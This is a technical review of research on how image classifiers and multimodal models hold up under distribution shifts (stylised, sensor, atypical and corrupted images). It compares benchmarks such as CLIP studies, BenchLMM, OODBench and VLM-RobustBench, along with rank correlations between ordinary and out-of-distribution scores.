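Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special image augmentation. On newly collected photographs, these methods added little or nothing to the accuracy predicted from a model's standard ImageNet score. The main exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on much more data, and their advantage was small. A model trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the prediction, several trained on a billion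 Instagram images scored 1.5 points above, and one trained on 300 million images scored 1.1 points above. Another model trained on the same 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the prediction.

Adversarially trained models scored above the trend line on neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 points in one of the two video datasets. But on that dataset, models with the standard ResNet-50 architecture had OOD accuracy 8.5 points lower with adversarial training than without it. No model in the main study had both large effective robustness and large relative robustness.

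Results were better for artistic styles. On the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, extra training data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. Without extra data, a combination of two augmentation methods gave 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points while raising OOD accuracy by 5.7. The common summary that only extra data produces effective robustness is therefore too strong for stylised images.

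Robustness to artificial changes in images was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Why CLIP was above the line

CLIP was the first widely known model to score far above the line on many natural shifts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that a picture and its caption received similar features. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model doesn't train on the benchmark's labelled images. Many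 multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5, use CLIP's image encoder.

Zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues suggested that a model not trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns that hold only in that dataset. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also differed from earlier classifiers in several other ways.

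In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of captions in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. This loss trains the model to give matching pairs similar representations and other pairs different ones.

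Researchers built ImageNet-Captions to isolate the effect of captions, using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images and text using CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both approaches showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy, and neither came close to the original CLIP's effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

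In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the images but removed nearly all of the language. They started from a model trained only on the images in YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier, giving an image a class label if its caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This text search labelled only 11% of the images.

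| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then labels from text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had nearly the same effective robustness as CLIP, and both beat models trained on ImageNet. The other candidate explanations accounted for CLIP's robustness no better than captions did. Trying more than a hundred combinations of prompts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Training on ImageNet images with contrastive losses produced little or no effective robustness. For training-set size, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a training set stay on the same line.

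They concluded that the kinds of images in the training data were the main cause. The controlled comparisons support this well, though the YFCC models were weak by any current standard and the experiments didn't identify which images mattered. A more varied collection might teach a model to ignore superficial differences. It might also just contain sketches and paintings like those in the test set. Later researchers tested this possibility by removing training images that were similar to the test set.

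Later comparisons also link robustness to pre-training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found high robustness in CLIP models pre-trained on six large image-text collections, but not in those pre-trained on ImageNet-Captions. Fine-tuning the robust models on ImageNet reduced their advantage but did not remove it. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP beat standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

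### Broken and reversed trends

Miller and colleagues had mostly found linear relationships between ID and OOD accuracy, but the relationship was less consistent across a larger set of dataset pairs. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. For some pairs, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy. For others, models with almost identical ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, or every model failed on the OOD images regardless of its ID accuracy. The remaining pairs showed no visible pattern.

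Wenzel and colleagues never saw a trend of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falling as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy from a single dataset, so they recommended improving it as the main way to improve OOD accuracy. Accuracy on other OOD datasets from the same task predicted OOD accuracy even better. Their results limit the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy to particular shifts more than they contradict it.

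Averages can hide this variety. The study reports mean ID and OOD errors for nine architectures, and the correlation between the two sets of means is about 0.95 (calculated from the published averages). Those averages alone would suggest that OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy almost exactly, but many of the individual pairs show no such relation.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that earlier studies had missed cases where out-of-distribution performance falls as in-distribution performance rises, because of how those studies chose models. They worked mainly with the Camelyon17 tissue slides. They retrained the last layer of ten pre-trained networks, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that pushes parallel copies of the layer to rely on different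 features.

Among models built on the same pre-trained network, those with the highest ID accuracy often did worse on slides from the new hospital. When Teney and colleagues plotted only standard models trained for ten passes, with all the pre-trained networks together, the downward trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' data. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets.

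The usual explanation is that models rely on a clue that is misleading on OOD images. Suppose 90% of the boats in the training photographs are on water and 90% of the cars are on roads, but the OOD test reverses these proportions. A model that judges only by background gets 90% on ID images and 10% on OOD images. A model that judges by shape might get 85% on both. Training that rewards ID accuracy favours using the background, and choosing the final model by ID accuracy discards the model that does better on OOD images.

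The Camelyon17 evidence mostly compares versions of one network whose ID accuracies differ very little, so it is weaker evidence about how a weak network compares with a much stronger one. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common inverse relations are. But their criticism of model selection applies more generally. Researchers who discard every model with less than the best ID accuracy cannot discover whether some of those models were better on OOD images.

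Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images from a dataset that other researchers had designed so that the label was linked to the geographic region. Some models were trained on the original labels and others on labels corrupted with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive for models trained on the original labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the model had memorised every label.

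To memorise a mislabelled picture, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each such detail may have little influence, but a shift that changes many of them at once can overturn the prediction. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the probability of an error after the shift is at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

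Here *k* is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and *τ* and *M* are lower and upper limits on the size of their weights. *γ* measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, *σ* bounds the shift's random variation, and *C* is the classifier's largest margin before the shift. With invented values of *τ* = *M* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.2, *σ* = 1 and *C* = 1, the bound is 39% for 100 irrelevant features and 89% for 200. More training data can worsen the problem, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels the classifier has more of them to memorise.

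The reversal required wrong labels, misleading clues and complete memorisation all at once. Sanyal and colleagues added the wrong labels to the satellite data themselves, and the dataset's designers built in the misleading clue. Without these additions, Miller and colleagues' satellite models followed a nearly perfect line. Web captions are noisy, but a model that sees most of them only a few times probably doesn't memorise them all.

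### LAION-C and other recent tests

Models now train on web collections such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of the distortions in the older ImageNet-C test are therefore no longer OOD for these models, so high scores on it need not reflect better generalisation.

They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each an unrelated picture of a similar colour. Others cover the object with stickers or geometric shapes, break the image into bent vertical lines, shift horizontal strips and colours, or change the brightness in a chequerboard pattern. Each distortion is applied at five strengths to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, which gives 131,040 images in total.

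Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. Average accuracy was around 60% or higher on ImageNet-C, but much lower on LAION-C, where it also varied more between models. For nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common out-of-distribution datasets. Models with similar accuracy on an older test can therefore differ widely on a newer one.

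Li and colleagues treat low accuracy as evidence that LAION-C is further from the training data. This part of their argument is a little circular, because a picture can be difficult without being unusual, and they adjusted the strongest distortions until either people or a standard vision model performed at chance. A separate measure supports their claim: the distance between image features is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. Low average accuracy on unfamiliar distortions is therefore not a general limit of computer vision, though these results are little evidence of how models perform on infrared images or X-rays.

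*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on visual changes of gradually increasing strength, again found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their better ID accuracy explained the gain, so size seems to have helped only by making the models better overall. In one family, DeiT3, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 once ID accuracy was held constant.

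*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how well 56 models could detect images from outside their training distribution, which is a separate task from classifying those images. Detection improved with accuracy on in-distribution images up to the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38), then declined very slightly (−0.082). A model may well classify sketches more accurately than its predecessor without becoming better at detecting that they are unusual.

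### What applies to multimodal models

The classifier studies give some support to the ranking claim, since better models usually do better on shifted images too, especially when the shift is mild. But the satellite classifiers behind the near-perfect line had trained on satellite images and were tested on satellite images from different years and regions. That shift is much easier than going from holiday photographs to aerial views, and no comparable line exists for models tested on infrared images without having seen any before.

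A tight line is also less likely across multimodal models because they don't share a training set. Miller and colleagues limited their conjecture to models trained on the in-distribution data by minimising average error, and Fang and colleagues found that models leave the line because they were trained on different images. Two multimodal models with equal general capability could easily differ on X-rays if only one was trained on medical images.

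There is no exact equivalent of ID accuracy either. General capability scores come from different questions, often in a different format, so subtracting a sensor score from an MMBench score doesn't give a robustness drop. Researchers can still fit a trend across models and see which are above it, but the result depends on the benchmark they choose.

A classifier always returns a label, but a multimodal model that answers in free text may refuse or reply in a form that the grader cannot read. If this happens equally often on photographs and infrared images, it lowers both accuracies by the same factor. The model then moves above the line for the same reason as the half-random classifier, even though it is no better at recognizing infrared images.

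*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of text-only language models, uses a method that would be useful for testing the ranking claim. It removes the part of each out-of-distribution score that in-domain performance predicts, then correlates the remainders across test sets. Applied to multimodal models, this would show whether those that do better on sketches than their in-domain performance predicts also do better than predicted on X-rays.

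One recent result suggests that vision-language models fail differently on OOD images than on difficult ordinary ones. *OODBench* (2026) compared failures on its OOD images with failures on difficult photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The correlation was −0.65, whereas different samples of difficult COCO photographs had correlations above 0.9 with each other. The correlation compares patterns of failure, so it doesn't mean that more capable models do worse on OOD images.

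The experiments on CLIP also suggest that OOD performance can improve without work aimed directly at OOD images. Nobody had selected the YFCC photographs to improve performance on sketches, yet models trained on them beat the ImageNet trend on sketches as well as on photographs. Broad data collection may be enough for styles that are common online. Ordinary web collections probably contain far fewer thermal images and CT scans, so developers may have to add those on purpose.

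## How later multimodal models rank on stylised, sensor and atypical images

MultiTrust gives no photograph score to compare with its sensor scores. *BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023), the older benchmark that supplied its sensor questions, tested ten models on both ordinary photographs and three groups of unusual images.

### Paintings, scans and aerial views

The artistic group has 500 pictures from COCO-O, 100 each of cartoons, paintings, sketches, handmade objects and tattoos. The sensor group has 200 images each of infrared street scenes, baggage X-rays, medical X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans. The third group covers particular uses, including aerial images, driving and video games. Models give free-form answers, and ChatGPT scores each one from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference answer. For example, when asked how many elephants are in a painting of seven, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5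 both answered five.

| Model | Photographs | Artistic average | Sensor average | Aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.5 | 62.6 | refused medical images | 69.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6 | 59.3 | 47.3 | 65.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.9 | 55.3 | 39.0 | 63.5 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 72.7 | 58.9 | 37.3 | 63.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 53.0 | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| MiniGPT4-v2-7B | 66.4 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 34.5 |
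| Otter-7B | 64.8 | 44.1 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 56.9 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-13B | 56.6 | 48.8 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 45.6 | 36.9 | 27.0 | 27.9 |

The models' ranking on photographs is fairly similar to their ranking on artistic styles, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.96). The correlation between photographs and the sensor average is 0.53, and with only nine models the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.88. Cai and colleagues publish the scores but not these correlations, which were calculated from their tables.

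The individual kinds of image differ a lot more than the averages do.

| Kind of image | Models | Rank correlation with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 10 | 0.93 |
| Medical X-ray | 9 | 0.85 |
| Infrared | 10 | 0.47 |
| CT | 9 | 0.43 |
| MRI | 9 | 0.25 |
| Baggage X-ray | 10 | 0.19 |

Each figure is imprecise, but the interval for aerial images (0.71 to 0.98) barely overlaps the one for baggage X-rays (−0.50 to 0.73). The ranking may hold for aerial images because they come from ordinary cameras in an unusual position, but that doesn't explain the result for medical X-rays. The better models of 2023 may have been trained on more chest X-rays than baggage scans, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

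The baggage result is hard to attribute to missing expertise because, as Cai and colleagues point out, recognising a knife or a hammer takes only common knowledge. InstructBLIP-13B, fourth on photographs, came last on baggage scans with 24.6. The wording of the questions may have lowered scores. For example, the question for one bag with no prohibited objects is "What are prohibited objects?" GPT-4V reports a gun, and LLaVA-1.5 reports a knife and scissors. A fifth of the scans contain nothing prohibited, so a model that assumes from such a question that a prohibited object is present will lose marks even if it can recognise objects accurately.

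The aerial scores also conflict with MultiTrust's. Aerial and driving scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.23 across MultiTrust's 21 models, but 0.80 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.95) across these ten. The images come from the same benchmark, so the difference must come from the models, the prompts or the grading. This makes it more likely that MultiTrust's strange aerial scores reflect something other than how well the models read aerial images. MultiTrust also found that BenchLMM's original grading prompt was noisy, so the true correlations may be higher than those in the table.

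Scores also depend on the task. The best average on artistic images here is 62.6, far below what the models tested in MultiTrust averaged when they only had to caption pictures from the same collection.

### When a weaker model overtakes a stronger one

Cai and colleagues conclude that doing better on photographs does not guarantee doing better on other styles. In their example, the 13B version of InstructBLIP scores 0.9 to 5.9 points higher than the 7B version on each of the five artistic styles, but lower on photographs (72.7 against 73.9).

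The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The two models are 1.2 points apart on photographs and 3.6 points apart on the artistic average, and a score near 57% on 500 pictures has a standard error of about 2 points. The larger model's advantage also doesn't extend to sensor images, where it is 1.7 points behind.

MiniGPT4-v2-7B and LLaVA-13B are a much clearer example. MiniGPT4-v2 leads by 9.8 points on photographs but trails by 13.3 on artistic styles and 13.2 on sensor images. Reversals that large are unlikely to be due to chance. So even with a correlation of 0.83 across ten models, the prediction for a particular pair can be badly wrong.

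In another test, Cai and colleagues kept the subject of the pictures roughly constant by using DALL-E 3, an image generator, to redraw the photographs in the five artistic styles. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 74.6 on the photographs to an average of 57.1 on the redrawn pictures, and InstructBLIP-13B fell from 72.7 to 64.0. LLaVA lost about twice as many points, although the two models scored almost the same on photographs. The redrawn pictures have similar layouts to the originals, but an image generator can easily add or remove an object, so some reference answers may no longer have been right.

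In a few categories, particular training data seems to matter more than general capability. On questions about video games, GPT-4V scored 74.0. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which ranked second on photographs, scored 21.4, below the older LLaVA-13B's 43.8. Cai and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V's training data included similar game images.

### Line drawings and objects in odd settings

*How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 open models on more than 4,000 questions about whether an everyday object is present in a picture or how many there are. The objects are partly hidden, in strange surroundings or bad weather, or have an odd pose, shape or texture.

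Nearly all the models scored above 90% on the first kind of question, but the published answer distribution shows that the correct answer to every yes-or-no question is yes. This undermines Tu and colleagues' conclusion that the models understand unusual images well. PandaGPT, an early open model, scored 100%, but its accuracy was 2% when the researchers reworded the questions so that the correct answer became no, for example by asking whether an object would be there after someone had removed it. Tu and colleagues infer that PandaGPT and another model, Fuyu, answer yes by default.

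The counting questions are more informative, although a model that always answered zero would score 31.6%. Eight of the 20 open models scored close to that, between 30% and 35%. The best open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, reached 65.6%.

This study has no general capability score, but six of its models also appear in BenchLMM. Across those six, the rank correlation between BenchLMM's photograph scores and counting accuracy is 0.83, though with so few models the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.98. The 7B version of InstructBLIP, which trailed the larger version on artistic styles, leads it by 11 points at counting objects in odd settings (62.5% against 51.5%). The counterexample from BenchLMM is therefore not evidence that the larger version is generally better with unusual images.

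Fuyu is a clearer exception to the general ranking. It has no separate vision encoder and feeds image patches straight into the language model. Tu and colleagues describe it as level with leading models on traditional benchmarks, but its counting accuracy of 30.7% is the lowest of the 20 models. Other models may handle unusual pictures better because their encoders were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, an advantage that ordinary benchmarks don't show. However, one model is not much evidence for this explanation.

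A stronger language model usually raised OOD scores in the LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl families, where training adjusts most of the model. It slightly lowered them on average in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, where training adjusts only a small part. The gap between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP was much larger than the effect of changing the language model. The two have similar designs, but InstructBLIP was trained on 13 vision-language datasets and MiniGPT-4 on only about 3,500 instruction examples. Tu and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's lead to its training data. InstructBLIP is also far ahead on ordinary photographs, so its OOD lead is also consistent with the general ranking.

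The sketch test uses simpler pictures than COCO-O. It has 2,000 line drawings of 50 common kinds of object, with two yes-or-no questions per drawing, and a second version with 50 rarer kinds. Models are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of objects present that the model reports). Rare objects lowered F1 by 4.4 points on average, and the best F1 score remained below 70%. Models with more powerful language models generally did better. A drawing made of a few lines contains little information, so more training on drawings would not remove all of the difficulty.

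GPT-4V was tested only on items that all four InstructBLIP models had got wrong, about 100 per task. It answered 71.2% of the counting questions correctly. This score can't be compared with InstructBLIP's, which is zero because of how the items were selected, and GPT-4V might have failed some questions that InstructBLIP got right. Still, a much stronger model can evidently answer many of the questions about unusual images that weaker models get wrong.

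### How OODBench chooses its items

*OODBench* is more recent and much larger, with about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Its pictures come from four collections of everyday and driving photographs, and include no X-rays or thermal images. It applies the term OOD to individual objects rather than whole pictures. An object qualifies if it is peripheral to the scene, such as something small in the background of a group portrait, or has an abnormal form, such as a skateboard made of cake.

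Selection relies mostly on two contrastive models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which each score how well an object's name fits the image. An item counts as hard if both scores are below a threshold and as simple if only one is. People then check the selection.

The reasoning behind this starts with contrastive training, in which the model has to pick out the caption of an image *x* from a list of otherwise random ones. If *p*(*c*) is how common a caption is overall and *p*(*c* | *x*) how probable it is for this image, Bayes' rule gives the probability that caption *i* is the true one:

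$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i \mid x)/p(c_i)}{\sum_k p(c_k \mid x)/p(c_k)}$$

A perfectly trained model reproduces these probabilities, so its score has to take the form

$$f(x,c) = \tau \log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x)$$

where *τ* is a constant and *b*(*x*) is the same for every caption of one image. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose that captions of a certain kind of dinner photograph mention a fork 20 times as often as captions in general. The logarithm is then about 3. If they mention forks no more often than usual, it is 0, even when a fork is in plain view. A low score therefore suggests an object that people rarely mention when they describe such a picture, and a multimodal model trained on captions will have learned little about it.

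Real contrastive models are not perfectly trained, so a low score can also mean that the encoder failed to detect a small or blurred object. The selection therefore includes both rare images and difficult ones.

Unlike most benchmarks of this kind, *OODBench* offers some evidence about training data. It examined 50 open models with sufficiently documented training data that included COCO. It applied the same selection method to COCO's training pictures and looked for the selected objects in the captions and other annotations the models had trained on. The upper confidence limit for the overlap was below 5% for 49 of the 50 models and below 2% for 27. The training text for those pictures therefore seldom mentioned the selected objects, but the models may still have often learned about similar objects from other pictures. Several of the 50 are only different sizes of the same model.

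### Ten models on ordinary, simple and hard items

For each item, a model answers two questions: "Does this image contain a [class]?" and the same question with "not contain". The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. This avoids the flaw in the earlier yes-or-no test.

| Model | Ordinary (ID) | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
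| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.93 | 69.56 | 59.05 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.67 | 73.01 | 66.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.14 | 64.36 | 61.14 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.81 | 63.03 | 60.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 |

The rank correlation is 0.71 between ordinary and simple items (95% interval 0.14 to 0.93), but only 0.13 between ordinary and hard items (−0.55 to 0.70). InternVL2.5 ranks third on ordinary items and last on hard ones, while Qwen2.5-VL rises from seventh to first. Accuracy falls by 21.6 to 33.2 points from ordinary to hard items, and models with higher accuracy on ordinary items tend to lose more.

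Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of general capability here, so these results are weak evidence that the general ranking disappears on hard items. Whether a photograph contains a prominent dog is an easy question, and eight of the ten models are within 3.6 points of each other, so small differences in prompting could reorder them. Much of the result also depends on a single family, since removing the two InternVL models raises the correlation to 0.55.

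### Why hard items can hide a correlation

Choosing items that encoders get wrong pushes accuracy towards the 50% that guessing would give. If a model recognises a share *k* of the objects and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{k}{2}$$

Suppose one model has 85% accuracy on ordinary items and another has 93%. By this formula, they recognise 70% and 86% of the objects. If the selection removes most of the objects that any encoder finds easy, each model's recognition rate might fall to a third of its original value. Their accuracies would then be 61.7% and 64.3%. The ratio between their recognition rates would be unchanged, but the better model's lead in accuracy would shrink from 8 points to less than 3. Minor differences, such as how a model handles the word "not", could then decide which ranks higher.

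The published ablations suggest that this concern is real. Accuracy was highest when a single contrastive model chose the items, fell when two had to agree, and mostly rose again with three. The developers chose two because they judged the resulting items closest to what is OOD for multimodal models. Their main evidence was that the models did worst on these items, which makes difficulty part of the definition of OOD. Using other pairs of contrastive models made little difference, changing the accuracy of the four models tested by about 2 points at most.

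Selecting items with CLIP could also disadvantage models that use CLIP as their encoder, whatever their general capability, but there is no clear sign of this. LLaVA-NeXT, which uses a CLIP encoder, ranks last on ordinary items but sixth on hard ones.

The correlation between ordinary and hard accuracy also depends on the source of the pictures. On COCO photographs alone, without the driving scenes, it is 0.53 across nine models. Some of the rankings are still surprising, with DeepSeek-VL-7B scoring 76.6% on the hard COCO items and GPT-4o 70.5%. Models that lose more accuracy on difficult photographs tend to lose less on OOD items. For example, Gemini loses 6 points on the difficult photographs and 25 on the OOD items, while LLaVA-NeXT loses 33 and 15.

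### The effect of the question on the ranking

On hard items, GPT-4o correctly says yes to 71% of the "contain" questions and no to 59% of the paired "not contain" questions. Qwen2.5-VL gets 50% and 88%. (For Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, the published precision and recall match the accuracy only if the two columns are swapped.) Qwen2.5-VL ranks first on hard items because it says yes less often, which helps it on the negated questions, but it reports fewer of the objects that are present than GPT-4o does.

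Across the ten models, accuracy on ordinary items has a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on hard "contain" questions and −0.87 with accuracy on hard "not contain" questions. These opposing trends largely cancel in the overall accuracy, which averages the two kinds of question. Neither kind alone measures vision fairly, because a model that answers yes whenever it is unsure gains on one and loses on the other. Averaging is meant to correct for this.

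A tendency to say yes affects counting questions less because it doesn't produce the right number. *OODBench* includes a series of increasingly difficult questions about images with at least two kinds of labelled object. The first question is whether an object is present, the second is how many there are, and the third is which of two kinds is more numerous.

| Question | Best on ordinary images | Best on hard images | Rank correlation |
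|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 94.8% (GPT-4o) | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 0.96 |
| Number | 58.4% (Gemini) | 42.8% (Gemini) | 0.81 |
| Comparison, with the count also right | 35.6% (Gemini) | 28.4% (InternVL2-8B) | 0.98 |

The presence figure is probably inflated, since the models rank in exactly the same order on presence as on the "contain" questions. The counting correlation of 0.81 is better evidence that the ranking holds on hard images. It is still 0.68 without LLaVA-NeXT and the two DeepSeek models, which are the weakest at counting on hard images. It also compares the same task on both kinds of image, whereas BenchLMM and MultiTrust compare different questions. The two sets of images are not matched for the number of objects, so the fall in accuracy is less informative than the order of the models.

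Changing the prompt has a similarly large effect. When the developers asked the models to work through the two original questions step by step, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary items and accuracy on hard items rose from 0.13 to 0.76. The increase may have little to do with vision. Under the new prompt, accuracy on ordinary items fell by 20 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 14 for GPT-4o, and it seems unlikely that reasoning made them so much worse at finding prominent objects. The evaluation searches each reply for "yes" or "no", and a long reply may contain both. Replies that are hard to score on every kind of image could produce such a correlation on their own.

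### Rankings by kind of image

In the table below, "best score" is the highest score from any model that took the full test. Scores are not comparable between rows. The main comparisons also don't include people, so GPT-4V's score of 55.0 on infrared images in BenchLMM may be close to or far below what a person would achieve.

The newest models included are from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. None belongs to the GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Qwen3-VL series.

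| Benchmark | Kind of image | Models compared | Is the general ranking preserved? | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Artistic styles | 10 | Mostly (0.83) | 62.6, GPT-4V |
| Cai and colleagues | Infrared, X-ray, MRI and CT | 9 | Uncertain (0.53) | 47.3, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
| Cai and colleagues | Aerial | 10 | Yes (0.93) | 69.7, GPT-4V |
| Tu and colleagues | Objects in odd settings, counting | 6 of 20 | Mostly, but few models (0.83) | 65.6%, Qwen-VL-Chat |
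| *OODBench* | Overlooked or odd objects, simple | 10 | Mostly (0.71) | 73.4%, GPT-4o |
| *OODBench* | The same, hard | 10 | No clear relation (0.13) | 68.7%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| *OODBench* | The same, hard, counting | 10 | Mostly (0.81) | 42.8%, Gemini |

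## Tests that ask the same question about an original and an altered image

Most of the comparisons so far used different questions for ordinary and unusual images. If researchers instead alter an image and ask the same question again, the reference answer and scoring also stay the same, so the robustness drop measures the effect of the alteration.

Pairing also makes the drop more precise. Let *p*₊ be the share of questions a model gets right on the original and wrong on the altered image, and *p*₋ the share where the reverse happens. For *n* questions, the drop and its standard error are

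$$\Delta = p_+ - p_-, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_+ + p_- - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered the same 869 questions about original images and mildly blurred copies. About 11% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about 8 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the original and blurred images had each come with a different set of 869 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points.

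*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) traces these tests to ImageNet-C and distinguishes them from adversarial tests, which search for the worst possible change to an image. The tests in this section use ordinary changes such as blur, noise and darkness.

### A weak model that looked robust

An early study shows why the drop in accuracy alone can mislead. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations*, Verma, Saeidi and colleagues asked three models the same questions about everyday photographs before and after applying three kinds of noise and three kinds of smoothing or blur. LLaVA scored about 73% on the originals and lost an average of 12.3 points over the six alterations, while InstructBLIP scored 71% and lost 11.4. LLaMA-Adapter-V2 lost only 0.1 points, but it had scored just 57% on the originals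 (averages calculated from the published accuracies).

After the most damaging alteration, the three models scored 54%, 55% and 53%, so LLaMA-Adapter-V2 was no better than the others on the altered pictures, even though Verma and colleagues describe it as more resilient. It probably seemed more resilient because it got less information from the original photographs. Its accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points when the researchers added noise, which is hard to explain as better vision.

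*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that noise, blur and snow damaged the models' image features, but that this damage did not fully carry over into their answers. The paper links this to its wider finding that visual information transfers poorly to the answers. A small drop in performance on altered images can therefore mean that a model makes little use of the image.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

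*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the most thorough paired test so far, corrects for this. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, 42 of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 altered settings. It used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder test with ten answer options and subjects ranging from economics to pharmacy. It directly compared nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

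Each model also answered every question without the picture. Visual gain (VG) is the accuracy that the picture adds, and relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of that gain which an alteration removes:

$$VG = acc_{original} - acc_{no\,image}, \qquad RCE = \frac{acc_{original} - acc_{altered}}{VG} \times 100\%$$

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2% on MMBench with the original pictures and 42.0% without any, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Strong upsampling, which enlarges the picture and fills in the missing pixels, lowers the score most, by 30.2 points. The relative corruption error, the share of the visual gain lost, is therefore 30.2/48.2, or 63%. On MMMU-Pro the model scores 35.2% with pictures and 23.8% without, a gain of only 11.4 points. The largest drop there is 9.0 points, less than a third of the MMBench drop, but it removes 79% of the gain.

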